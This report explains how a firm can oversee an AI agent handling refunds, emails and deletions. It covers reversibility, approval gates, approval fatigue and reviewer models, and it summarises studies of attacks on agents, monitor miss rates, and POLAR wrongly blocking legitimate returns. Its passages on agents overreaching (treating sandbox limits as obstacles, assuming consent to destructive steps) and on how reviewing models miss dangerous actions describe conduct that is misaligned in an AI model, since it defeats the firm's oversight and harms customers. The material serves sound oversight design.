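| Action, if wrong | Class | *r* | *C* | *D* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an account or calculate a refund | No-effect | – | – | – | £0 |
| Edit a record, such as the delivery address on an unshipped order | Restorable | 0.95 | £2 | £40 | £3.90 |
| Issue a £60 refund | Compensable, if the customer will pay it back | 0.5 | £6 | £60 | £33 |
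| Email a customer the wrong refund amount | Compensable | 0.8 | £5 | £60 | £16 |
| Email a customer somebody else's address | Irreversible | 0 | – | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Delete an account, with a 30-day backup and a weekly check of deletions | Restorable | 0.95 | £10 | £500 | £34.50 |
| Delete an account, with no backup | Irreversible | 0 | – | £500 | £500 |

An action's class shows what kind of recovery is possible, not how much is at stake. Deleting an account with a backup is restorable and issuing a refund is only compensable, yet their residual losses are nearly the same. If a customer wrongly receives a £3 voucher and spends it, the firm can't recover it, but loses only £3. An employee can put a supplier's bank details back exactly as they were, but if the firm paid a £9,000 invoice in the meantime, the money may have gone to a stranger. Waghmare and Sufi make the same point and don't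 offer reversibility as a replacement for judging severity or authorisation. An agent that reads the account of a customer who never contacted the firm has changed nothing, but it still shouldn't have read the account.

The weekly check in the table matters as much as the backup. Suppose nobody checks deletions, and the firm learns of a mistake only when the customer next tries to log in. If she logs in every six months, the chance that she does so within the 30 days is about one in six. With *r* at 1/6, the residual loss is about £418, not far below the £500 for having no backup. The deletion could still be reversed within the 30 days, but the firm usually wouldn't learn of the mistake in time.

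The firm can now replace *D* with *L* in the earlier formula for expected harm, *p* × *m* × *D*. A better model lowers *p*, a more attentive reviewer lowers *m*, and backups and cancellation periods lower *L*. The firm can therefore make an agent safer without improving either the AI or the person who checks it.

### Why harder-to-undo actions deserve more scrutiny

Even if residual loss already covers the cost of a mistake, a firm that acts whenever benefits exceed costs ignores what it might learn by waiting. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses decisions about developing wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. An owner who leaves the land wild can decide whether to build after learning more about its value, but once the land is built on, that information comes too late. Preserving the land therefore has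 an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk.

Suppose the agent is 99% sure that two accounts are duplicates, and the firm has no backup. Deleting a real duplicate saves £10 of future confusion, and deleting a real customer's account costs £500. The expected gain from deleting now is

$$0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 500 = £4.90,$$

so a simple calculation says to delete. But the agent could instead email the customer to ask whether both accounts are hers and wait a week for the answer. If the delay costs £1 of the £10 benefit and the answer settles the matter, the expected gain is 0.99 × 9 = £8.91. Waiting a week without asking would give only £3.91. The answer is therefore worth £5, the 1% chance of a mistake multiplied by the £500 it would cost.

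If the firm keeps the backup and checks deletions weekly, a mistake costs £34.50 and the answer is worth only about 35p. Waiting for it costs 99p, so the agent should delete the account straight away. The accuracy and the benefit of tidying up are the same in both cases. The agent should ask in one case and not the other only because the firm's ability to recover differs.

The argument assumes that waiting will bring information and keep both options open. If the employee who reviews a deletion sees only what the agent saw, and has no time to look further, the delay may gain the firm nothing. Waiting can also remove an option. If an order looks fraudulent and the courier arrives at four o'clock, doing nothing until tomorrow means that the parcel leaves. In such cases, the agent should take whichever step is easier to undo, which is to hold the parcel in this example.

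### What carries over from single-turn use

Choices that are harder to undo still deserve more scrutiny when an agent acts, because quasi-option value doesn't depend on who makes the choice. An employee who reread an email before sending it, but not a draft before saving it, was already following this rule. When she oversees the agent, she has to apply it to different things and at different times.

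With an agent, she has to judge a sequence of actions rather than the single output she judged with a chat assistant, because steps that are harmless separately may cause harm together. Reading a customer's account has no effect and emailing a supplier is routine, but an agent that reads the account and then emails the supplier may disclose the customer's details. In the two o'clock example, the firm could have restored the deleted account from a backup at any point before the refund. Restoring it at nine would not recover the £60 or unsend the email. The number of steps also matters, because an employee who can correct one wrong record in three minutes needs 20 hours to correct 400.

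Waghmare and Sufi provide some evidence that looking at the sequence of actions catches more attacks. They replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs from two test suites, some of which contained attacks on the agent. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. A rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have stopped 18 of those actions. A second rule also considered what the agent had done earlier. Once the agent had read any data, this rule blocked every call that could send data out, unless the destination was on an approved list. It would have stopped all 29. The 11 extra cases all came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, because a request to a website can carry data to whoever runs it. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the count fell back to 18, so the second rule is an improvement only if leaks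 through web visits are a realistic danger.

An action's class also depends on the state of the system when the agent acts. This was true in single-turn use, but the employee could see the state for herself. She knew she could change the address on an order because she could see the parcel still on the shelf. Whoever sorts an agent's tools does so weeks in advance, when nobody knows where any particular parcel will be. After dispatch, the same edit can still be reversed in the record, but the parcel goes to the wrong house. Similarly, in tests by Waghmare and Sufi, reopening a closed browser tab brought back an unsaved draft in some browsers and types of text box but not in others, so any single label for "close tab" would sometimes be wrong.

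Finally, the time for recovery starts when the agent acts, not when a person finds out. Suppose the firm's payment provider lets it cancel a refund within six hours. An employee who issues a refund at 9 a.m. knows about it and has until 3 p.m. to cancel it. If the agent issues one at 2 a.m., the period ends at 8 a.m., an hour before she arrives. The provider's terms are the same, but the agent's refund is no longer restorable by the time anyone sees it. The firm could ask for a longer cancellation period, have someone on call, or hold the agent's refunds until 9 a.m.

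### How reliably people can sort tools

Sorting tools in general is much harder than it is for the firm, which has five tools and knows its own business. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to AI agents. They drafted the ratings with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, because he lacked evidence about how the other two worked.

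| Level in the draft registry | Tools in registry | Tools rated in the review | Review gave the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | 34 | 28 |
| Restorable | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| Compensable | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| Hard to recover | 39 | 33 | 11 |
| Irreversible | 115 | 34 | 30 |
| Total | 536 | 148 | 75 |

Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were higher. The review was not independent, because Sufi is one of the two authors and, for 139 of the tools, he approved in batches ratings that an AI had proposed. Some of the proposals were wrong. For example, the AI suggested "no effect" for a browser search tool because it had missed an option that writes the results to a file. The match rate therefore doesn't measure how accurate the registry is or how often two experts would agree.

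The ratings disagreed mostly in the middle of the scale. At the two ends, 58 of 68 ratings matched. In the three middle levels, only 17 of 80 did, and the review confirmed just one of the 31 tools that the draft called restorable. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who would carry out the recovery, which depend on the particular business rather than the tool. A firm can probably rely on a general list to identify tools that only read data or that publish things to the world. For most tools in between, it will have to look at its own backups and permissions.

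Existing labels don't solve the problem. Under the same protocol, a tool's developer can mark it as read-only, as destructive or as reaching outside systems. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own levels, 118 of the 481 tools they could compare got a different level from the one in the registry, 85 of them higher and 33 lower. The labels can't express compensation, so all 13 compensable tools in the comparison got the wrong level by the registry's standard. More worryingly, the labels put ten tools that the registry rates as irreversible in the no-effect level. The registry's own ratings are drafts, so each difference shows only that somebody should look at the tool. The protocol itself warns users not to rely on labels from sources they don't trust.

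### Searching for an inverse automatically

Fixed labels can't reflect the current state of the system, so some researchers have software classify each action at the moment of the call. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that intercepts each action an agent proposes and searches for a way to reverse it. For every tool that changes something, a person first records whether another tool can undo the change exactly, the same tool can undo it under some condition, a further action can compensate for it with a stated loss, or the change is permanent because it uses something up or reaches the outside world. POLAR combines these entries with the current contents of the database to determine whether the condition for an undo is met.

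Each step *u* in the proposed recovery gets a score φ(*u*) between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the confidence of the person who wrote the entry, and a compensation scores *w* × (1 − *loss*). An effect that nobody can reverse scores 0. The score for the whole recovery is that of its weakest step:

$$\varphi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \varphi(u)$$

If a recovery needs one step that scores 0.99 and another that scores 0.85, its score is 0.85. Adding an email to a customer would reduce the score to zero. In the main experiments, POLAR blocked any action that had no complete recovery or scored below 0.80. POLAR never carried out the recoveries, so a high score means only that the written entries contain a way to undo the action, which may be untested.

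Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six AI models on simulated customer-service work for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The gains were clearest for weaker models at the airline, where the score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose from 0.35 to 0.46. The score of the strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.66 to 0.54 at the airline and from 0.38 to 0.17 at the shop.

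The losses at the shop most likely occurred because POLAR blocked actions that customers had asked for. There, it most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which count as effects on the outside world. With one model, it blocked returns 150 times. Kang and colleagues offer this explanation cautiously because nobody labelled the blocked actions as harmful or legitimate.

The gains may not come from the search either. A separate airline test restricted POLAR to exact inverses. None of the airline's tools had one, so POLAR blocked nearly every change to a record. The average score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent that makes many bad changes may do better simply because it can make fewer changes. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than harm prevented, so they may miss expensive mistakes that POLAR stopped.

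The result at the shop is more useful for the bicycle firm, because its agent is mostly there to issue refunds and send emails, and neither can be exactly reversed. If a rule blocked every action without a good way to undo it, the agent could only read accounts and edit records. The difficulty of undoing an action is a reason to check it rather than forbid it.

### How common irreversible actions are

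If irreversible actions are rare, checking them all may take little effort. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best available estimate. It examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through the company's Claude models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, by contrast, 21% of the tools are irreversible. The two figures come from different tools and definitions, but one would expect irreversible actions to make up a smaller share of calls than of available tools if agents spend most of their time reading and editing.

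The estimate has several weaknesses. Claude classified the calls, and for privacy reasons nobody at Anthropic could inspect the underlying data, though the company checked the method against internal data where possible. Claude judged each call separately, so it would have missed harm that arises only from a sequence of calls. It also could not tell real work from tests. The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Because Anthropic sampled calls rather than jobs, long programming sessions with hundreds of small edits make up a large share of the sample. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where version histories make many changes easy to reverse.

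Even when a small share of calls is irreversible, a large share of jobs can include one. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible and they were spread evenly, a job of 50 calls would have a 33% chance of containing at least one. In practice they will cluster in certain kinds of work, including customer service. If the bicycle firm's agent makes ten calls per request and one sends an email, which is irreversible in Anthropic's example, then 10% of its calls are irreversible, more than 12 times the average. At 1,000 requests a month, it sends 1,000 emails. The firm would learn more from a week of its own agent's logs than from any published average.

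## Decide which actions wait for approval, and from whom

The bicycle firm's agent sends 1,000 emails a month, and any of them could disclose something the firm can't take back. An employee who had to approve each one would spend hours reading messages that are nearly all fine, and she might eventually stop reading them carefully. The firm has to decide which actions the agent may take without approval and who approves the rest.

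### When asking is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *L* the residual loss if it goes ahead, and *q* the chance that the approver catches the error. (In the earlier notation, *q* is 1 − *m*.) Without a gate, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a gate, the firm pays the cost of asking, *c*, and still suffers the errors that the approver misses, so its expected cost is

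$$c + p \times (1 - q) \times L.$$

This is lower than *p* × *L* when

$$p \times q \times L > c.$$

The cost *c* covers the approver's time and any harm from the delay. Suppose the employee spends one minute on each request, which costs the firm 50p, and catches three in four errors. The table applies the rule to actions from the firm's list, with invented error rates.

| Proposed action | *p* | *L* | *p* × *q* × *L* | Ask? |
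|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 1% | £3.90 | £0.03 | No |
| Issue a £60 refund | 2% | £33 | £0.495 | No, but only just |
| Issue a £600 refund | 2% | £303 | £4.55 | Yes |
| Delete an account, with a backup and a weekly check | 1% | £34.50 | £0.26 | No |
| Delete an account, with no backup | 1% | £500 | £3.75 | Yes |
| Send a freely written email that might disclose an address | 0.1% | £2,000 | £1.50 | Yes |

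On these figures, the agent could issue refunds of up to £60 by itself and ask about larger ones. With the backup, it doesn't need to ask about deletions, so money spent on recovery also saves the employee's time.

The rule leaves out the correct actions that an approver refuses by mistake. If she refuses a correct action with probability *f*, and each such refusal costs *B*, asking pays only when

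$$p \times q \times L > c + (1 - p) \times f \times B.$$

Most proposals are correct, so even a small *f* matters. If she wrongly refuses 1% of correct refunds and each of these refusals costs the firm £20 in complaints and lost goodwill, they add about 20p to the average cost of a request.

### How extra requests use up attention

So far *q* has been fixed, but an employee's attention depends on how much she has to read. Suppose the agent proposes 300 actions in a month. Ten have an expected loss (*p* × *L*) of £50 each, and the other 290 have an expected loss of £0.50 each. Suppose also that the employee catches 90% of errors if she sees only the ten, but 40% if she sees all 300.

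| | Ask about the ten | Ask about all 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss she could prevent | £500 | £645 |
| Chance of catching an error | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Expected loss she does prevent | £450 | £258 |
| Cost of asking, at 50p each | £5 | £150 |

The 290 extra requests prevent £58 of small losses, but her lower attention lets through another £250 of losses from the ten expensive actions.

A request therefore has a cost that doesn't appear in anyone's timesheet. If the firm already asks about *n* actions with a combined expected loss *S*, one more action with expected loss *x* is worth asking about only when

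$$q_{n+1} \times x > c + (q_n - q_{n+1}) \times S.$$

The last term is the harm from paying less attention to everything else. If *S* is £500, a request that lowers *q* by a tenth of a percentage point costs 50p in missed errors, which is also the cost of the minute the employee spends on it.

Leaving aside the cost of asking, checking all 300 actions would instead prevent more losses than checking only ten if the employee still caught more than about 70% of errors at that volume, or if each of the 290 smaller actions had an expected loss above about £2.16. It would also prevent more if the firm couldn't tell which ten actions were the expensive ones. If only five of them were among the ten it asked about, the employee would prevent £227 of losses, compared with £258 from checking everything. With six, she would prevent £272.

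Poor sorting is probably the most likely of these in practice, because ratings often disagreed in the middle of the reversibility scale. But if we count the employee's time, asking her about the 290 loses money even if she never tires, because each request costs 50p and prevents at most 45p of loss.

### Evidence that approvers stop paying attention

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many approval requests, most of them harmless. The best-known figure comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which originally asked users for approval before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

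A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are for safe commands. If one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect approver accepts 99% and an approver who reads nothing accepts 100%. Real users accept fewer than 99%, so they must refuse some prompts for reasons other than danger. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests they read plans more carefully, but they may also reject plans they dislike without thinking them dangerous.

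Measuring *q* requires knowing which requests should be refused. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is much better evidence of fatigue than the 93% figure, though it comes from a company that was arguing for replacing manual approval. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they had less to lose than an employee protecting her firm's accounts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop from 17% to 5% is between different groups of people. Testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have worked differently from the start.

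With these catch rates in the earlier example, asking about the ten actions would prevent £85 in losses, and asking about all 300 would prevent £32. The shorter list is still better, but it fails to prevent £415 of the £500 at stake, so a firm can't assume that approvers will be careful just because they receive fewer requests.

Too many requests can also lead people to switch the gate off, which makes *q* zero for high-stakes actions too. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, according to Anthropic's August post. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. The reports leave out sessions in which automatic approval did no harm, so we can't tell from them how risky it is.

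Some tools offer to make an approval permanent, so a choice someone made while tired can become a standing rule. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny varied with trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because someone who approved twenty refunds on a busy afternoon may not have decided that the agent should always issue them.

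### A simulated reviewer with limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect of fatigue on a set of 125 proposed actions by coding agents. A language model or a fixed rule scored each action for risk, and those above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability on the ℓ-th request was

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr),$$

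where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, has a 50% chance of catching one at the 50th request and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
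|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the same study, Turan compared policies using a penalty of 1 for a needless request and 50 for an automatically allowed catastrophe. Without fatigue, asking about almost everything gave the lowest penalty. When Turan included fatigue, it was safer to let some actions through unreviewed.

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed formula, not from observing people. The percentages also don't transfer to the bicycle firm. In the test set, 83 of the 125 actions were either dangerous or needed approval, so even the safest policy sent most of them to the reviewer. At a firm where 2% of actions are wrong, the safest share to send to the reviewer would probably be far smaller.

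Turan also had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one rated 45 safe. Models playing roles are weak evidence of how people judge, but the firm's employees could easily disagree too. If two of them disagree about whether a £50 goodwill refund is acceptable, nobody can say whether the agent has made an error until the firm writes down its policy.

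### Rules that users write in advance

People who tire of answering the same question could answer it once and let software apply the answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach in August with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

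One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI model passed on to them. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
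| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent, including writing rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests for overreaching actions approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules got the least protection. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. All the assistant's attempts to read private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking any legitimate action. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for these actions, though participants couldn't have known in advance what the assistant would attempt.

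Fatigue doesn't explain these results well. The group with the most requests approved the smallest share of overreaching actions, and eighteen requests in about ten minutes isn't a heavy load. In the automated-review group, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to participants, who still approved nearly half of them. Referring an overreaching action to a person may therefore achieve little if they don't see what is wrong with it.

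Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help. In the group that approved every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Without that action, the approval rates in the three groups fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, so the ranking doesn't depend on it.

The experiment involved no real money or messages, and the three designs differed in more than who wrote the rules. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rule-writing group did significantly worse than the group that had to approve each action, but not significantly worse than the group with automated review. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rule-writing group after the original random assignment, although an analysis without them gave a similar result.

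Rules are useful to the firm when they settle a question in advance. If the AI is told to "ask before sending email", the employee has 1,000 decisions to make a month. The firm could instead tell it to "send the order-confirmation template to the address on the order" and "never email one customer's details to another", so that she decides only the cases those two rules don't cover.

### Sorting by reversibility may not reduce requests

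Sorting tools by reversibility may not reduce the number of approval requests, even though the agent no longer has to ask before taking restorable actions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed their recorded agent runs to compare two approval rules. In 1,209 harmless runs, a rule requiring approval for every change would have produced 1,895 requests. Their reversibility rule, which also took account of what the agent had read earlier, would have produced 1,904. Both rules would have produced the same number of requests in 1,196 of the runs.

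They conclude that the results don't support the hypothesis that the approval burden would be lower. Saving a copy of a file before the agent changed it removed just one approval request from the harmless runs. A stricter rule that required approval only for high-severity actions needed 1,087 requests but would have stopped only nine of the 29 harmful actions that the reversibility rule covered.

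Presumably few of the changes in these runs were restorable, so exempting them removed few requests, while treating web visits as possible leaks added some. The rule also required approval for every compensable action, however small. Under the *p* × *q* × *L* rule, the firm would require approval for a £3,000 refund but not a £3 voucher, even if both were in the same class. To reduce requests, the firm has to set thresholds by expected loss or make more actions restorable. The replay only counted requests, so it can't show how people would have answered them.

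### Fixed rules first, then a person

Systems usually combine rules with human judgment in a sequence of three checks, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes as the approval gate. Rules that forbid an action come first and override everything else. Rules that allow low-risk actions come next. Any action that neither set of rules covers goes to a person for approval.

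At the bicycle firm, the first set might forbid exporting the customer list. The second might allow the agent to read accounts, edit unshipped orders and refund up to £60 to the card used for payment. The employee would then review larger refunds, unusual emails and deletions without a backup.

Fixed rules are cheap to run and stay consistent however many actions they check, but they can test only what somebody thought to specify. A rule can check that a refund is below £60 and goes to the original card, but it won't detect that the order belongs to a different customer with a similar name. It may also need a running total, or the agent could issue twenty £59 refunds to one account without reaching the limit.

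Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sets out a similar scheme, with a middle level at which the agent goes ahead but tells an operator. It also recommends that unanswered requests time out and go to a second reviewer or a safe default, so the agent doesn't wait forever. The safe default is whichever step is easier to undo, such as holding a refund until morning, and silence should not count as approval.

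The approver should be someone who can recognise the error, and that isn't always the most senior person or whoever is on duty. In the model of advice described earlier, a person adds little when she has the same information as the AI. An employee who sees only the agent's summary of two similar accounts is unlikely to notice that they belong to different people, but the customer can settle the question in one reply. For an unusual supplier invoice, the best approver may be whoever placed the order. AWS also recommends recording who approved each action and why, and monitoring the length of the queue. If the queue is growing, the firm can tell that its approver is overloaded before a missed error reveals it.

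The firm can also have people approve a whole plan once instead of each step separately. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that work this way. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and then of the finished changes. Reviewing a plan gives the approver more context and interrupts her less, but the plan can't include what the agent has not yet discovered. An employee who approved "find the order, check the refund period, refund the customer" at the start of the two o'clock case would have seen no sign of the later deletion. Approval of a plan should therefore cover only the steps listed in it.

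### A second model as the approver

A firm can put another AI model between fixed rules and a person to review proposed actions. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without review. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, except for rules broad enough to permit almost any command.
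- Changes to files inside the project folder also run without review, because programmers can inspect and reverse them through version control.
- Everything else goes to the second model, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

The second model works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no, and Anthropic tells it to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. On its own, the filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

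The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so it evaluates the proposed action rather than the agent's argument for it. When it blocks an action, it returns the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage, and has to request approval to act outside it. In OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue for using a separate reviewer because an agent trained to finish tasks tends to treat such a boundary as an obstacle, while a reviewer with no task to finish doesn't have that incentive.

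In an illustration of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing model, which rejected seven. The agent found another way to proceed in four cases and stopped to ask a person in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

The coding tool Cursor applies something close to the *p* × *q* × *L* rule. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that they told Cursor's reviewing model to be more lenient when the stakes are low. The model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Neither company's blocking rate is directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, which is a share of harmless actions only. All these figures come from the companies that sell the products.

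### What the error rates mean in practice

Even a 0.4% error rate matters because it applies to a very large number of harmless actions. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and the second model performs as Anthropic reported in March.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 16.6 | 39.9 | 56.5 |
| Allowed | 3.4 | 9,940.1 | 9,943.5 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

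The model blocks 57 of the 10,000 actions. About 40 of those are harmless, and three or four dangerous actions pass. Roughly 70% of the blocks are false alarms, but a person reviewing them would still find a dangerous action in about three of every ten, compared with one in 500 without the model. If only two of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, about 96% of the blocks would be false alarms, and she might well start to ignore them.

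The number of dangerous actions that pass is very uncertain, because the 17% comes from only 52 cases, of which the model missed about nine. A 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%, which means between two and six of the 20 dangerous actions would pass. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the interval doesn't account for them.

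In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The firm's agent could make the same mistake by closing a customer's account because she wrote "sort it out".

Auto mode's miss rate appears lower in newer figures, at least for obvious dangers. In Anthropic's August experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, a miss rate of 11%, while the testers missed 86%. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers stopped six that it had allowed. Its block rate did not change with session length.

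This larger sample doesn't replace the 17%, because its planted commands were clearly dangerous. The 52 earlier cases came from an agent that was trying to help and went too far, which is harder to recognise. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a miss rate well above Anthropic's.

Some errors occur because the reviewing model is given only the text of a command. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a command to clear out old build files. Depending on a settings file, the same command deletes only those files in one project but the source code in another. Their reviewer, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then gives a model a summary of what changed, and undoes the changes if the model rejects the command.

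In one set of tests, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems, including auto mode. In a second set, where the harmful behaviour was inside a tool the command started, the rates were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Wu and colleagues were testing their own design, and they ran auto mode with other companies' models, so the comparison doesn't measure Anthropic's product as its customers use it. The method also works only when an action's effects stay inside the copy, so the firm could try out a database edit this way, but not a refund or an email.

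A second model changes the earlier calculation because it is cheap to run and doesn't tire. If it caught 83% of errors among the firm's 300 actions, it would prevent £535 of expected loss, more than the £450 the employee would prevent by checking ten. With the employee still checking those ten, the two together would prevent about £612 if their misses were independent, or £570 if the model caught none of the errors she missed. The 83% rate comes from coding, and a model may do worse on refunds, where the evidence is often in a phone call or a returned parcel.

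Anthropic and OpenAI still leave some decisions to people. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, requests to let Codex operate an app on the user's computer go directly to the user.

### The same arithmetic as deferral, with a different consequence

The same rule applies to advisory AI that handles some cases and defers the rest. The earlier rule was to pass a case on when *a* > *h* + *c*/*D*, where *a* was the AI's chance of error and *h* the person's. For an agent, *p* replaces *a*, *L* replaces *D*, and *h* becomes *p* × (1 − *q*), the chance that an error remains after the approver has looked. The inequality then simplifies to the same condition as before, *p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

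When advisory AI failed to pass a case on, the result was usually a wrong label that somebody could still correct before using it. But when a reviewing model lets three dangerous actions through, the agent carries them out, and the firm has to rely on whatever recovery measures it has arranged.

An action's consequences can also spread to later steps, so *L* has to include the losses from what the agent will do because of that action. In the two o'clock case, deleting an account with a backup had a residual loss of £34.50, which didn't justify a request at a 1% error rate. But a wrong deletion led directly to a wrong refund and a wrong email. Adding their residual losses of £33 and £16 brings *L* to £83.50 and raises *p* × *q* × *L* from 26p to about 63p, more than the 50p cost of asking. The agent should therefore ask before the deletion when it is about to act on the result, though it could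 tidy up the same two accounts without asking if no later action depended on them.

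## Show the approver what the action will do

An employee at the bicycle firm who checks a drafted email can read all of it before it is sent. But when she is asked to approve an action, she often sees only a command, such as `delete_account(4417)`. She has to work out what the command will do, and the facts she needs may have appeared several steps earlier. In the two o'clock case, a request for approval before the deletion would have helped only if it had shown her that the two accounts might belong to different people.

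### Commands that hide their effects

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a coding agent that runs `cargo build`, a routine command for compiling a program. The approval prompt shows only that command, but the program relies on a malicious outside package, so the build also runs a script that reads the user's private login key and changes her settings. In another example, a user asks Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt shows a dense script that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and searches for the result. The prompt also offers to stop asking about that kind of edit.

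Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the paper's 290 reports of file damage. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the approval request was uninformative in 31, with six reports involving both. There were often other causes too. Across all 290 reports, the AI model's mistakes contributed to 168 and the software around it to 218.

These counts don't show how often unclear requests cause damage, because people rarely report requests they understood and refused. The classification also has no category for a clear request that somebody approved anyway, so it can't show how much damage clearer requests would have prevented.

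Even a clear request may get only a glance. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions, allowing more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. Some look mainly at one detail, such as the file name (32%) or the command or title (25%). More than three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These figures are self-reported and probably overstate how careful people are, given how few of Anthropic's testers refused a planted dangerous command. The firm should therefore put the most important fact in the first line of the request.

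### Approving a plan, a step or a finished batch

The employee can approve the work before the agent starts, before each action, or after the agent has prepared a set of changes that haven't yet taken effect.

| What she approves | Errors she can find | Errors she can't find |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | A misunderstood goal, a missing step, a step that the firm forbids | A wrong amount or account that the agent chooses later |
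| Each step | A wrong amount, recipient or tool | An earlier mistake on which the step relies, unless the request includes it |
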